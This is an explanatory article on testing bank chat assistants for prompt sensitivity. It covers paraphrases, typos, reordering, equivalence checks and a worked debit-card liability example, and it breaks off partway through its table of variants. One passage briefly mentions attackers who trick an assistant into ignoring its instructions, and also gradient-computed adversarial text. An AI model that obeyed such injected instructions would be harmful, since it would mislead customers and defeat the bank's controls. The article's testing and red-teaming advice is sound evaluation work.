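# Paraphrase and perturbation testing of language models in finance

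## Why the wording of a question can change a model's answer

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. Banks have begun using these models to answer customers' questions about accounts, cards and loans, and the answer can depend on how the customer words the question. Suppose a customer with a fixed-rate loan types, "Can I repay my loan early without a fee?" and the bank's assistant replies that early repayment is free after the second year. Another customer, at the same point in the same kind of loan, types, "is there a penalty if i clear my lone ahead of time", and the assistant replies that a 1% charge applies. Both customers are asking the same thing about the same loan terms, so at least one of them has received a wrong answer.

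Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's answer to change when the wording of its prompt changes but the right answer does not. The prompt is the whole text that the model receives. In testing, the original question is called the seed question, each reworded, reordered or misspelled version of it is a variant, and a change in the substance of the answer between the two is a flip. "Yes, it's free" and "No, there is no penalty" are not a flip, even though they begin with opposite words, because one customer asked whether it was free and the other asked whether there was a penalty.

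### How wording enters a bank's application

A model usually receives a customer's question together with other text. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*, a report on 15 trial applications from 10 banks, describes what this text usually contains. One bank gave its website chatbot fixed instructions to consult a store of the bank's documents before every answer. The instructions also mapped out the bank's products, defined which questions were out of scope and set the tone. Some of the banks also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the bank's documents for passages close to the customer's query and adds them to the prompt. The model then generates its answer from one long text containing the instructions, passages and query, and the wording of any of these can affect the answer.

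A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, and each token it generates depends on all the tokens before it. "Fee" and "penalty", for example, produce different tokens. This process doesn't guarantee the same answer to two sentences with the same meaning. The model has to learn that consistency from its training data, and it does so imperfectly. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training models to be less sensitive to phrasing, cites a finding by Aissi and colleagues that models by default group prompts internally by the words they share more than by what they mean.

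Wording can also change which passages a retrieval system gives the model. The bank splits its documents into chunks, for example one per clause of a loan agreement, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The system converts each query in the same way and retrieves the few chunks with the nearest vectors. A question about repaying early "without a fee" may retrieve the early-repayment clause, but if the customer writes "penalty", the system may retrieve the clause on late payments instead, and the model will then accurately summarize the wrong passage. A tester who looks only at the final answers can't distinguish this from a fault in the model, so it helps to record which passages the system retrieved for each variant. Banking vocabulary makes the problem worse. When cleaning their training data, some of the Hong Kong banks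 replaced "overdraft", "credit line" and "credit facility" with the single term "overdraft facility", but customers still use whichever term they know.

Some applications change a query's wording before the main model receives it. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) suggests, among other controls, a tool that screens each query and may reject it, replace terms in it or have another language model rephrase it. This screening can enlarge or remove a small difference between two queries.

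A small change in a model's probabilities can also change its response when they are close to a threshold. A bank may instruct its assistant to decline any question that the supplied documents don't answer, or to withhold a result unless its confidence is high. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority gives examples of both. Suppose a model gives "no charge applies" a probability of 52% and "a charge applies" 48%, and a new wording lowers the log-odds of the former (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) by 0.2. The 52% becomes 47%, so "a charge applies" is now the likelier answer. Had the model started at 95%, the same change would have taken it to 94% and the likelier answer would have stayed the same. Changed answers should therefore be most common on questions where the model is already close to undecided, which in a bank tend to be the ones with exceptions and conditions attached.

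Wording also carries information about the person asking. A customer who writes "early repayment charge" and "APR" sounds more like someone who has read the agreement than one who writes "will they sting me if I pay it off". Models train on text in which experts and beginners get different replies, so these cues can alter how much detail or how many warnings an answer contains. Some of this variation is useful, and a bank may even intend it. The Hong Kong report lists adjusting the tone and length of responses as one use of sentiment classification. The variation becomes a problem when the shorter or friendlier answer omits the condition that decides whether the customer pays.

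The effect of a phrasing often depends on the question, so a bank is unlikely to find one wording for its fixed instructions that works best everywhere. Sadrieh tested four models from two families and found that, on average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the particular example. On two tests of language understanding, the figure passed 70%. Phrasings that helped with some questions hurt with others, and a single template was rarely the best or the worst throughout. Better instructions may well raise a bank's average score, but they give little assurance that the model will answer the next customer's question correctly.

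### Noise, error and attack

Three other problems produce symptoms that look like prompt sensitivity, and each calls for a different remedy.

A model's answers to two wordings can differ because of random variation alone. Most applications choose each token partly by chance, so identical wording can get different answers on different runs. Suppose an assistant answers "free" in 70% of runs and "1% charge" in 30%, whichever of two wordings it receives. A tester who tries each wording once will still see different answers 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) and may blame the wording. To distinguish random variation from an effect of wording, testers need to run the identical prompt repeatedly, which is known as a same-prompt control.

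An assistant can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it tells every customer, in every wording, that a charge applies when none does. If its answer flips between two questions with the same right answer, at least one reply is wrong, but the absence of flips does not show that the replies are correct. Accuracy scores, in turn, can miss inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings. The 20 mistakes under each wording might fall on the same questions or on different ones. If they are all different, 40 of the 100 questions get a right answer under one wording and a wrong answer under the other, even though the two accuracy scores are equal.

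Unlike the customer who typed "lone", a deliberate attacker wants the system to fail, and may for instance write a query that tricks the assistant into ignoring its instructions. This difference affects which wordings a bank should test. It needs phrasings that ordinary customers plausibly use, in roughly the proportions they use them, and, for attacks, the worst phrasing anyone can find. Banking documents tend to blur this distinction. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority lists typos and misspellings as "adversarial examples", next to attacks that use a model's gradients (internal information about how its output responds to its input) to compute misleading text. The Association of Banks in Singapore places its suggestion of a robustness score under "red teaming", the practice of deliberately provoking a system into bad behaviour. A bank that treats misspellings as a security matter may record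 which attacks it blocked without learning how its assistant treats customers who can't spell.

### From formatting studies to current models

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues varied only features of the prompt that carry no meaning, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats, as Sadrieh recounts. That figure is a maximum, so it is weak evidence about the typical gap. It also comes from models that are now several generations old.

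Other work from the same period found that rewording affects results as well as punctuation does. Mizrahi and colleagues ran paraphrased instructions through 20 models on 39 tasks, for a total of 6.5 million instances, and found that rewording changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Cao and colleagues examined whether larger models are less sensitive to wording. Average performance rose between the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat models, but the standard deviation across prompts also rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156. The larger model's best and worst prompts were about 45 points apart.

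Today's models are far better, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of how much of the problem remains. It tested 18 models on 136 families of four short tasks that people find easy. Each family has a seed prompt and three close variants, made by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. Each model answered every prompt six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The paper also measured how often a model would get a whole family right, meaning no mistakes in 16 answers, four to each prompt. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

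The second measure is strict by design. If a model gets a prompt right in *c* of its six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), and the family's score is the product of these chances over its four prompts. One wrong answer in 24 runs therefore cuts a family's score from 1 to 5/15, or one third. Some of the drop from 97% to 86% comes simply from requiring all 16 drawn runs to be correct.

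The pattern of the mistakes suggests that wording is at least partly responsible. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, which chance alone can't easily explain. The other half came from prompts with mixed results, which looks more like random variation. Among the 12 best models, all the failures in a family were on a single prompt, with the other three solved every time, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure. A model that lacked the skill would have failed on prompts across the family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

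These results can't be converted directly into a flip rate for a bank. Kelly and colleagues didn't require variants to keep the same correct answer, so their test covers more than paraphrase. They kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed, which makes failures more common than in everyday use. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter little for an assistant that handles typed questions. On the text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

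There are also reasons to expect worse results in a bank. The models in this test had no fixed instructions or retrieved documents, so two of the causes described above could not affect their answers. They also mostly ran at high settings for reasoning effort, the amount of working a model does before it answers, which make answers slower and more expensive. When the researchers turned Google's Gemini 4 Carbon down from high to low effort, its family score on mathematical and algorithmic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Small models did much worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 68.7% of prompts right on a single try but only 18.6% of families right throughout. Banks have good reasons to choose small models for live chat. One bank in the Hong Kong trials found that a model with 14 billion parameters took about half as long to respond as a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series, at around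 80% of the performance. The published scores of the best models are therefore a poor guide to how a bank's assistant will perform, and the bank has to test its own application as it will run.

### What supervisors ask

US agencies have set no specific expectation here. On 17 April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They excluded generative AI from the new guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but added that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls on such tools. The guidance isn't enforceable, though supervisors can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, the agencies said they plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative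 AI, "in the near future".

Singapore's central bank issued final AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that the oversight requirements apply from October 2027 and the controls over an AI system's life cycle from October 2028. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) noted that the draft guidelines listed testing among those controls.

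Advice on varied wording comes from less binding documents. The Association of Banks in Singapore suggests that banks test alternative phrasings of their own instructions and consider scoring how well performance holds up under perturbations, or changes to the input. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority warns of "sensitivity to minor alterations" in prompts and suggests typos as a robustness test. It also describes a bank that used language models to draft several phrasings of each customer question and had its experts check them. The bank wanted the phrasings as training data, but the same method can produce test variants.

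## When two differently worded questions should get the same answer

A changed answer counts against a bank's assistant only if the variant should get the same answer as the seed question. Testers have to decide whether it should before they run the test. "It asks the same thing" can refer to two different standards, and most disputes about test results come from confusing them.

### Same meaning and same answer

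Under the strict standard, two questions should get the same answer if they mean the same thing. *Propaganda AI* (2025), a study of how models' responses diverge, defines two statements as equivalent if and only if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be too. Questions are neither true nor false, but the definition can be extended to them by comparing their correct answers. A(*q*, *s*) is the correct answer to question *q* in setting *s*, which includes the product's terms, the applicable law, the date and the facts about the customer. Two questions, *q* and *q′*, are strictly equivalent if A(*q*, *s*) = A(*q′*, *s*) in every possible setting, and answer-equivalent in a particular setting if the equation holds there.

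"Answer" here means the full information the customer needs. If a bare "yes" or "no" counted as the answer, "Is there a fee for early repayment?" and "Is there a fee for paper statements?" would have the same answer at any bank that charges for neither.

"Can I repay my loan early without a fee?" and "Is there a penalty for early repayment?" are not strictly equivalent. If the loan carries a 1% early repayment charge and nothing else, that charge is the answer to both questions. If it carries no penalty but a $50 administration fee, the literal answers differ because the fee is not a penalty. A tester who required strict equivalence would have to discard the second wording, along with most of the ways real customers depart from the bank's vocabulary. Answer-equivalence, which requires only that both wordings should get the same answer, is therefore usually the better standard. *Revealing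 what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used a similar standard, asking annotators whether two wordings were interchangeable "without changing the desired answer or behavior".

Under the weaker standard, a judgement that two questions should get the same answer holds only for its setting. Suppose a country's law lets borrowers cancel a new loan within 14 days at no charge. On day 10, "Can I cancel my loan?" and "Can I pay my loan back now without a charge?" have the same practical answer. On day 30, the customer can no longer cancel but can still repay without a charge if the contract allows it. In a country without such a law, the answers may differ from the first day. The bank therefore needs to recheck a set of variants written for one product or country before using it for another.

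### Pairs that look equivalent

Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) treat expert and lay wordings of a question as equivalent in *Expect the Unexpected*, which introduced the FailSafeQA benchmark of questions about company filings. For example, the expert asks, "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" and the lay version is "Why did the company make more money in 2017?"

Revenue is what a company takes in, but "make more money" can also refer to profit, what remains after costs. Suppose a company's revenue rose from $100 million to $120 million because it bought a rival, while its costs rose from $90 million to $115 million. Its profit then fell from $10 million to $5 million. The expert's question about revenue has a clear answer, the acquisition. If the lay question is about profit, its premise is false, and a good assistant would point that out. Even when revenue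 and profit both rise, they may do so for different reasons, such as an acquisition and a one-off tax gain. The pair is answer-equivalent for a filing in which revenue and profit rose for the same main reason, but its equivalence is doubtful for other filings.

Kamble and colleagues graded each variant against the same reference answer as the original, so a model that correctly explained the profit could have been marked wrong. Their general principle is narrower than their example suggests, requiring the same answer only if the query is clear and targets the same information.

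Small edits can also change the correct answer to a banking question. If a bank accepts notice by phone or by app, it should answer yes to "Can I give notice by phone?" and no to "Must I give notice by phone?", because the first asks about permission and the second about a duty. On a credit card, a payment reduces the debt, whereas a balance transfer usually brings in debt from another card, often for a fee. "Transfer" and "payment" may still be interchangeable for a customer moving money out of a current account.

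Without "in March", the question "What was the overdraft rate in March?" has no definite answer unless the rate has never changed. One of the shortened queries in FailSafeQA similarly drops a reference to the company's filings. The omission is harmless when the model's prompt contains a single filing, but if an assistant searches ten years of filings, the query doesn't specify which one the customer means.

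Negation can reverse a question's meaning or barely change it. "Which purchases does my card insurance not cover?" should get the opposite list to "Which purchases does it cover?", but "Isn't there a fee?" should get the same answer as "Is there a fee?", even though it suggests that the customer expects one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) handled this problem by instructing the model that paraphrased its test questions not to use negations.

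### Letter typos, digit typos and names

Misspelling a word in a question usually doesn't change what the question means, but mistyping a number usually does. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) applied this distinction when prompting models to judge statements about tables. They instructed the models to correct typos in letters but generally to leave typos in numbers alone, since the new number may still make sense. In one of their examples, changing "over 5 years" to "over 10 years" turned a statement the table supported into one it contradicted.

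The difference comes from redundancy. Only around 1% of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings are English words, so "laon" in a question about borrowing is almost certainly "loan". But every number from 1,000 to 9,999 is a possible amount of money, so a reader can't tell from the text that one of its digits is wrong. Suppose a customer can withdraw up to $1,000 a day. The right answer to "Can I withdraw $500 today?" is yes, but with $5000 it is no, even if the extra zero was a slip. A tester who recorded that "no" as a flip would mark a correct answer as a fault.

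A typo in a word can sometimes change the correct answer. "I am now a UK resident" and "I am not a UK resident" differ by one letter, and the difference may decide which accounts the customer can open. Automatically generated typos can introduce this kind of change, since 23.2% of the spelling errors in FailSafeQA replace a word with a similar-looking real one. Some numbers, on the other hand, contain redundancy that helps reveal typos. Card numbers end in a check digit, which lets software detect any single wrong digit. The software can't work out which digit was wrong, so the assistant should ask the customer to type the number again.

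Names need the same care as numbers when a system acts on them. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models that call tools, which are software functions that take parameters such as a name or a date. The researchers told the model that generated their typos not to alter proper nouns, but it still produced "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith" in one hospital booking. If a bank customer types "Send $200 to Jonh Smith" and has a saved payee called John Smith, the assistant should probably suggest that payee and wait for confirmation. If the name is spelled correctly, it may be right to prepare the payment straight away. A test that required the same behaviour in both cases would wrongly count the request for confirmation as an error.

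### From different answers to a fault in the model

The usual argument for blaming the model has four premises, though most papers state only some of them:

1. The two questions have the same correct answer in this setting.
2. A reliable assistant gives the same substance in reply to any two such questions.
3. The assistant's two replies differ in substance.
4. The difference comes from how the model handles the wording.

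*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* argues more briefly that any change in performance must be due to the model's robustness, because its paraphrases keep each question's intent and reasoning requirements. This argument depends heavily on the paraphrases keeping both, which the pairs above show is easy to get wrong.

Premise 2 fails for questions with several good answers. If a customer asks how to start saving, one reply might recommend a regular transfer on payday and another an emergency fund, and both could be right. The premise is most likely to hold when a contract, a price list or a law determines the answer.

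Premise 3 has proved weaker than early studies assumed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from the scoring. Rigid matching rules marked correct answers as wrong for using a synonym or a different phrase. When an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) replaced those rules, the variation between templates fell substantially.

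Premise 4 can fail because of random variation or because the system retrieved a different passage for each wording. This hardly matters to the customer, because if the first three premises hold, at least one reply was wrong or incomplete, and the bank's application is at fault whichever component caused the error. Premise 4 does matter when the bank decides what to repair.

Another objection to premise 2 is that a good assistant should respond to what the wording reveals about the customer. Suppose one customer asks "What are the terms for deferring a payment?" and another writes "i cant make this months payment pls help". Both need to know whether they can defer, for how long and at what cost. But the second also seems distressed, and a good adviser would reply more gently, use simpler words and perhaps mention where to get help with debt. Sending both customers the same text would serve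 at least one of them less well.

This objection is right about presentation but not about substance. Tone, order, length, examples and offers of extra help can vary. Eligibility, amounts, deadlines, conditions and required steps should stay the same, because they decide what a customer can do, owes or is entitled to. Cautions can be a matter of style or substance. "You may want to check your agreement" is mostly style, but "interest continues to build up while you defer" affects the customer's decision, so an answer that leaves it out differs in substance. A useful test is whether a customer might reasonably act differently depending on which reply they relied on.

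### An investor's view in five wordings

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a preliminary draft by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), includes a set of supposedly equivalent prompts that readers can judge for themselves. The researchers described two clothing businesses and asked for a choice, A or B. Their original question opened with "From your viewpoint as an investor in this startup" and then asked which business model was more likely to succeed. They wrote four rewordings, ran all five versions 20 times each in August 2025, and compared the probability of choosing A.

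Moving the investor clause to the end of the question produced results that differed from the other wordings by 8.4 to 28.1 percentage points. Changing "is more likely to succeed" to "has the greater likelihood of success" moved the result 16.5 points from the original. Replacing "likely" with "probable" moved it only 3.2 points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Some of the five wordings are better paraphrases than others. One replaces "this startup" with "it" and "business model" with "one", which leaves the reader to work out what the pronouns refer to. In the version with the moved clause, "succeed from your viewpoint as an investor" could mean success as investors define it, such as a high return. The range of 8 to 28 points includes comparisons with both of these, so some of those differences may reflect a real change in the question. The 16.5-point shift is harder to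 attribute to a change in meaning, because those two wordings differ in little more than grammar. It is about as large as the 15.8-point shift from asking for a founder's viewpoint instead of an investor's, which is a different question.

By contrast, asking which business model was "a better idea" changed the meaning of the question but moved the result by only 0.3 points. Testers therefore can't use a language model's responses to decide whether two questions are equivalent.

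The experiment used a single pair of businesses, so it can't show how often wording matters in other cases. It also measured shifts in probability, which don't always change the final choice. When Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, the probability of A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, but A was always the more likely choice.

The researchers compare their results with surveys of people, citing Schuman and Presser's 1981 work on attitude questions, in which wordings with the same intended meaning produced different patterns of response. They conclude that anyone who uses a model to label text should try several wordings, as survey researchers do in pilot studies. The comparison suits questions about an investor's opinion, which have no agreed right answer, and people may form an opinion as they answer a survey. But a bank's assistant should give the same answer about a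 repayment charge however the customer words the question, because the loan agreement has already fixed the charge.

### How testers check equivalence

Some test sets have been built without checking that the paraphrases kept their meaning. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of clinical models, points out that PaRTE, an earlier framework for measuring consistency under paraphrase, had no such check. Testers who do check mostly use software, because they produce thousands of variants.

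One method applies the strict definition directly by using an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to test each pair in both directions. This tends to reject good pairs when one text contains extra detail. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) took 1,000 trivia questions and paired the shortest correct answer to each with the longest, for example "Charles Darwin" with a sentence that also gave the year he published *The Origin of Species*. Both answers in every pair stated the same key fact, but the average entailment score was only 0.291 out of 1. The experiment compared answers, but customers' questions are likely to raise the same difficulty, since one person asks about a fee in five words and another first explains when and why they took out the loan.

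Embedding similarity tends to make the opposite mistake. The tester accepts a pair if the two questions' vectors are close enough, which mainly shows that the questions share a topic. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled with numerical details, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. An article on InfoQ, a software news site, describes a system that reused stored answers when a new banking query looked similar to an old one. The system matched "I don't want this card anymore" to instructions for closing an investment account, with 88.7% confidence. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, the false positive rate reached 99% for some embedding models.

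LLM judges can take context into account, and they have become a common choice. *Brittlebench* (2026) used one to check 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark. But LLM judges can miss distinctions that matter to a particular business. The judge in AgentRobustBench gave full marks to a paraphrase that changed "account number" to "account ID" in a request to open a bank account, though at many banks an ID could just as well be a login name. The same judge identified "variance measure" as a poor substitute for "standard deviation" but scored that pair 3 out of 5, and Zhou and colleagues counted only scores of 2 or below as a shift in intent.

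The methods also give different results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied several of them to one set of reworded instructions. Embedding similarity averaged 0.93, well above the common threshold of 0.80. Three language models gave average ratings of 79% to 84%, and human annotators gave 76 out of 100. These scales aren't directly comparable, but a tester who looked only at the embeddings would have had almost no reason to doubt that the rewordings kept the original meaning.

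Combining methods helps. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used an entailment filter, LLM judges and human annotation, and its conclusions held under a stricter rule that kept a paraphrase only if every judge accepted it. The example panel it gave was GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, which come from the same company and may well make the same mistakes. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compared its software's decisions with human judgements on 1,072 pairs and found agreement of 96.9% to 98.0%. The two papers report the same number of pairs for each of the three benchmarks they share, so they probably use the same annotations and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

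Wrongly treating even 2% or 3% of question pairs as equivalent can distort a test of a good assistant. Suppose the assistant's answers differ on 5% of pairs, and 3% of all pairs aren't really equivalent. If the assistant correctly gives different answers to the two questions in each of those mismatched pairs, they account for three fifths of its apparent inconsistencies.

People disagree about equivalence too, and often see it as a matter of degree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a dataset in which four annotators each rated 500 pairs of Quora questions from −5 to 5. A general annotator can't know that a particular loan has an administration fee but no penalty, so a bank needs reviewers who have the product's terms in front of them. Even experts can be too generous if they see the seed question first, because they already know what the variant is supposed to mean. A more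 reliable, though slower, method is to have two experts each answer one of the questions, using the same documents and for the same customer, and compare their answers. If the answers differ, a third expert can check whether the questions differ or the documents are unclear. If the documents are unclear, the bank has to fix them before it can fairly test the assistant on that question.

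## Building a set of rephrased, reordered and misspelled queries

Once a bank has decided what counts as the same answer, it can build a test set in six steps. A tester chooses the seed questions, lists the facts that every variant must keep, applies the changes, checks that each variant still has the same right answer, removes near-duplicates and records where each variant came from. Software can produce thousands of variants quickly, so most of the human effort goes into listing the facts and checking the variants.

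### Choosing the seed questions

A bank can find its customers' most common questions in its chat logs, and wrong answers to these affect many people. But a set chosen by volume alone would be mostly balance checks and forgotten passwords. Questions about stolen cards or missed payments are rarer, and a wrong answer to one can cost a customer hundreds of dollars. If 20 of the 10,000 questions a bank receives each week are about liability for a stolen card, a random sample of 200 will probably contain none of them. The bank can instead draw some seed questions at random and choose others for the harm a wrong answer could do. It should report results for the two groups separately, because the combined set no longer reflects what customers usually ask.

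Taking the first questions in a dataset instead of drawing them at random can skew the results. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) compared 41 small language models, using only the first 500 test questions from most of their datasets. In an air travel dataset, the most common type of request made up 74.6% of those 500 questions, compared with 70.8% of the full test set.

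Each seed should be a complete question in plain language, so that any difficulty comes from the variants. For the FailSafeQA benchmark, Kamble and colleagues had a language model rewrite every seed as a clear, standalone question without courtesies. A message from a bank's logs needs the same rewriting if it contains typos or refers to something earlier in the conversation.

The tester records the facts that decide the answer alongside each seed query. The tester can find these facts by changing one at a time and checking whether the right answer changes. In "Can I take $500 out of my savings account today for a holiday without losing interest?", the amount, the account and the date may all matter, but the holiday doesn't, so variants can drop the holiday but must keep the rest.

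### Types of change

A paraphrase changes the words and grammar of a question but keeps roughly the same level of formality. For example, "What do you charge for an international transfer?" can become "How much does it cost to send money abroad?" Lay wording also replaces technical terms with everyday ones, so "How do I set up a standing order for my rent?" becomes "How do I make my rent go out by itself every month?" The everyday term sometimes means something slightly different. An annual percentage rate (APR) usually includes certain fees as well as interest, so "What's the APR?" and "What interest do you charge?" can have different right answers.

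Many people type fragments into a chat window, as they would into a search engine. "atm fee abroad" is a fair variant of "What fee do you charge when I use an ATM abroad?" if the bank has only one such fee. But fragments easily lose a detail that determines the answer. *FinInteract* (2026), a set of 173 ambiguous financial questions in English and Chinese, includes "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" For the 2023 financial year, either $46.75 billion for the whole company or $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment is a defensible answer. Shortening a question about the segment to "meta operating income 2023" would therefore change the likely answer by about $16 billion.

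Other fragments make sense only in context. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant that customers of Ryt Bank in Malaysia can use to make payments. One customer asked how to add favourite payees and then typed "How many can I save?" Any variant of that second question has to include the earlier message as context.

Reordering changes the order of the facts or options in a query. The answer to "Is an overdraft or a personal loan cheaper for borrowing $500 for a month?" should stay the same if the loan comes first. But the order is sometimes part of the request. A customer who writes "pay my rent, then move what's left to savings" wants the rent paid first.

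Software can imitate typing mistakes by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, or by deleting, doubling or transposing letters. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, used all four methods on 5%, 10% or 20% of the words in their test messages. Digits and names need protection from these changes, for the reasons given earlier. Brom and Weigang also removed the accents from Portuguese text, which many people leave out when they type quickly. This is usually harmless, but it can change a word's meaning. In Spanish, "pago" means "I pay" and "pagó" means "he paid" or "she paid", so a missing accent could turn a question about a past payment into one about a future payment.

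When customers speak to an assistant, speech-recognition software introduces a different kind of error as it turns their words into text. Developers usually judge this software by its word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of British accents and financial voice assistants, points out that this measure treats all words equally, although a mistake in an amount, a date or a merchant's name can change what the assistant does. *SpeakPay* (2026) tested a Nepali speech recognizer. Even after it was adapted to financial speech, its transcripts gave the right type of request 98% of the time but the right amount only 54% of the time. Type, amount and recipient were all correct in 33% of cases.

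Errors that a tester invents may fall mostly on harmless words, so it is better to run recordings through the speech recognizer that the bank will use. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test with 641 banking queries in Wolof, a West African language, which models can receive as either clean transcripts or a recognizer's real output. The prompt for the recognizer's output also warns the model to expect errors, so any difference between the two scores reflects the warning as well as the errors. A model that sees only the transcript can't tell when the recognizer has turned "fifteen dollars" into "fifty dollars", so it is more useful to test whether the assistant repeats the amount and waits for the customer to confirm it.

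In multilingual countries, customers often mix languages within a sentence. A Malaysian customer might type "nak transfer RM200 ke akaun mak", which combines Malay and English and means "I want to transfer 200 ringgit to mum's account". Someone who speaks both languages has to write or check these variants, because other reviewers can't tell whether a fact has changed.

Irrelevant additions include greetings, apologies and background stories. In *The Hidden States Cookbook*, Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026) added such material to public datasets, along with self-corrections, follow-up questions and mild typos. Some of these additions may be relevant. For example, they put "I'm receiving an error message" before "What can you do to unblock my pin?", and a bank might reasonably give different advice to a customer who is seeing an error. "Hope you're having a good day" would have been less likely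 to change the correct answer.

A good set contains some queries with a single change and others with several. Single changes make it easier to see which kind of wording causes a failure, while combinations are closer to what people type.

### A lost debit card in ten versions

Imagine a US customer who loses a debit card, finds that a thief has spent money with it and asks the bank how much of the loss is theirs to bear. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits the amount. The text is in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It sets three levels of liability:

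- If the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, they owe at most $50, or the amount the thief took before the bank was told if that is less.
- If the customer tells the bank later than that, they owe at most $500. This consists of up to $50 of what the thief took within the two business days, plus whatever the thief took after them, if the bank can show that a prompt report would have prevented it.
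- If a statement shows an unauthorized transfer and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, there is no upper limit for transfers after those 60 days and before the report. The bank again has to show that an earlier report would have prevented them.

The two business days run from when the customer learned of the loss, even if the card went missing earlier. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, excludes from the count the day the customer found out and any non-business day.

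The seed question is:

> My debit card went missing on Monday, March 2. I noticed on Wednesday, March 4, and notified the bank on Friday, March 6. On Thursday, March 5, there was an unauthorized $600 purchase. How much am I liable for?

The right answer is $50. The customer found out on Wednesday, so the two business days were Thursday and Friday, and the report came in time. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) works through the same sequence of days with a $100 transfer and reaches the same limit.

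The tester also has to state the assumptions behind the right answer, because a state law or the customer's own agreement can set a lower limit. Benton notes that the terms of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard generally give consumers zero liability, with some exclusions. If a bank's account agreement includes those terms, the right answer may be $0. This example assumes that no lower limit applies and that the bank has given the customer the disclosures the regulation requires.

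Every variant has to keep five facts: the customer lost a debit card, they noticed on Wednesday, they told the bank on Friday, the thief spent $600 before then, and the customer wants to know what they owe. A variant can leave out Monday, because the day the card went missing doesn't affect the answer. It has to keep Wednesday because, if the customer had noticed on Monday, the two business days would have ended on Wednesday night, Thursday's purchase would have come after them, and the customer could owe $500. Variants can also omit the calendar dates if they keep the weekdays, since everything happened within one ordinary week.

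| No. | Type | Variant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paraphrase | On Wednesday, March 4, I realized that my debit card had been missing since Monday. I reported it on Friday, March 6, but a thief had already spent $600 with it on Thursday. What's my share of the loss? | Keep |
| 2 | Lay wording | some crook blew $600 on my debit card thursday. i lost it monday but only noticed wednesday and i told you friday. how much am i on the hook for? | Keep |
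| 3 | Fragment | lost debit card noticed wed told bank fri $600 fraud thurs how much do i owe | Keep |
| 4 | Reordered facts | How much am I liable for if there was an unauthorized $600 purchase on my debit card on Thursday, March 5? I notified the bank on Friday, March 6, after noticing on Wednesday, March 4, that the card was missing. | Keep |
| 5 | Typos | My debti card went missing on Monday, March 2. I notcied on Wednesday, March 4, and notifed the bank on Friday, March 6. On Thursday, March 5, there was an unathorized $600 purchse. How much am I laible for? | Keep |
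| 6 | Speech-to-text | my debit card went missing monday march second i noticed wednesday march forth and notified the bank friday march sixth on thursday march fifth there was an unauthorized six hundred dollar purchase how much am i liable for | Keep |
| 7 | Mixed languages | Se me perdió la debit card el lunes and I didn't notice until Wednesday. Le avisé al banco el viernes, pero someone had already spent $600 on Thursday. ¿Cuánto tengo que pagar? | Keep |
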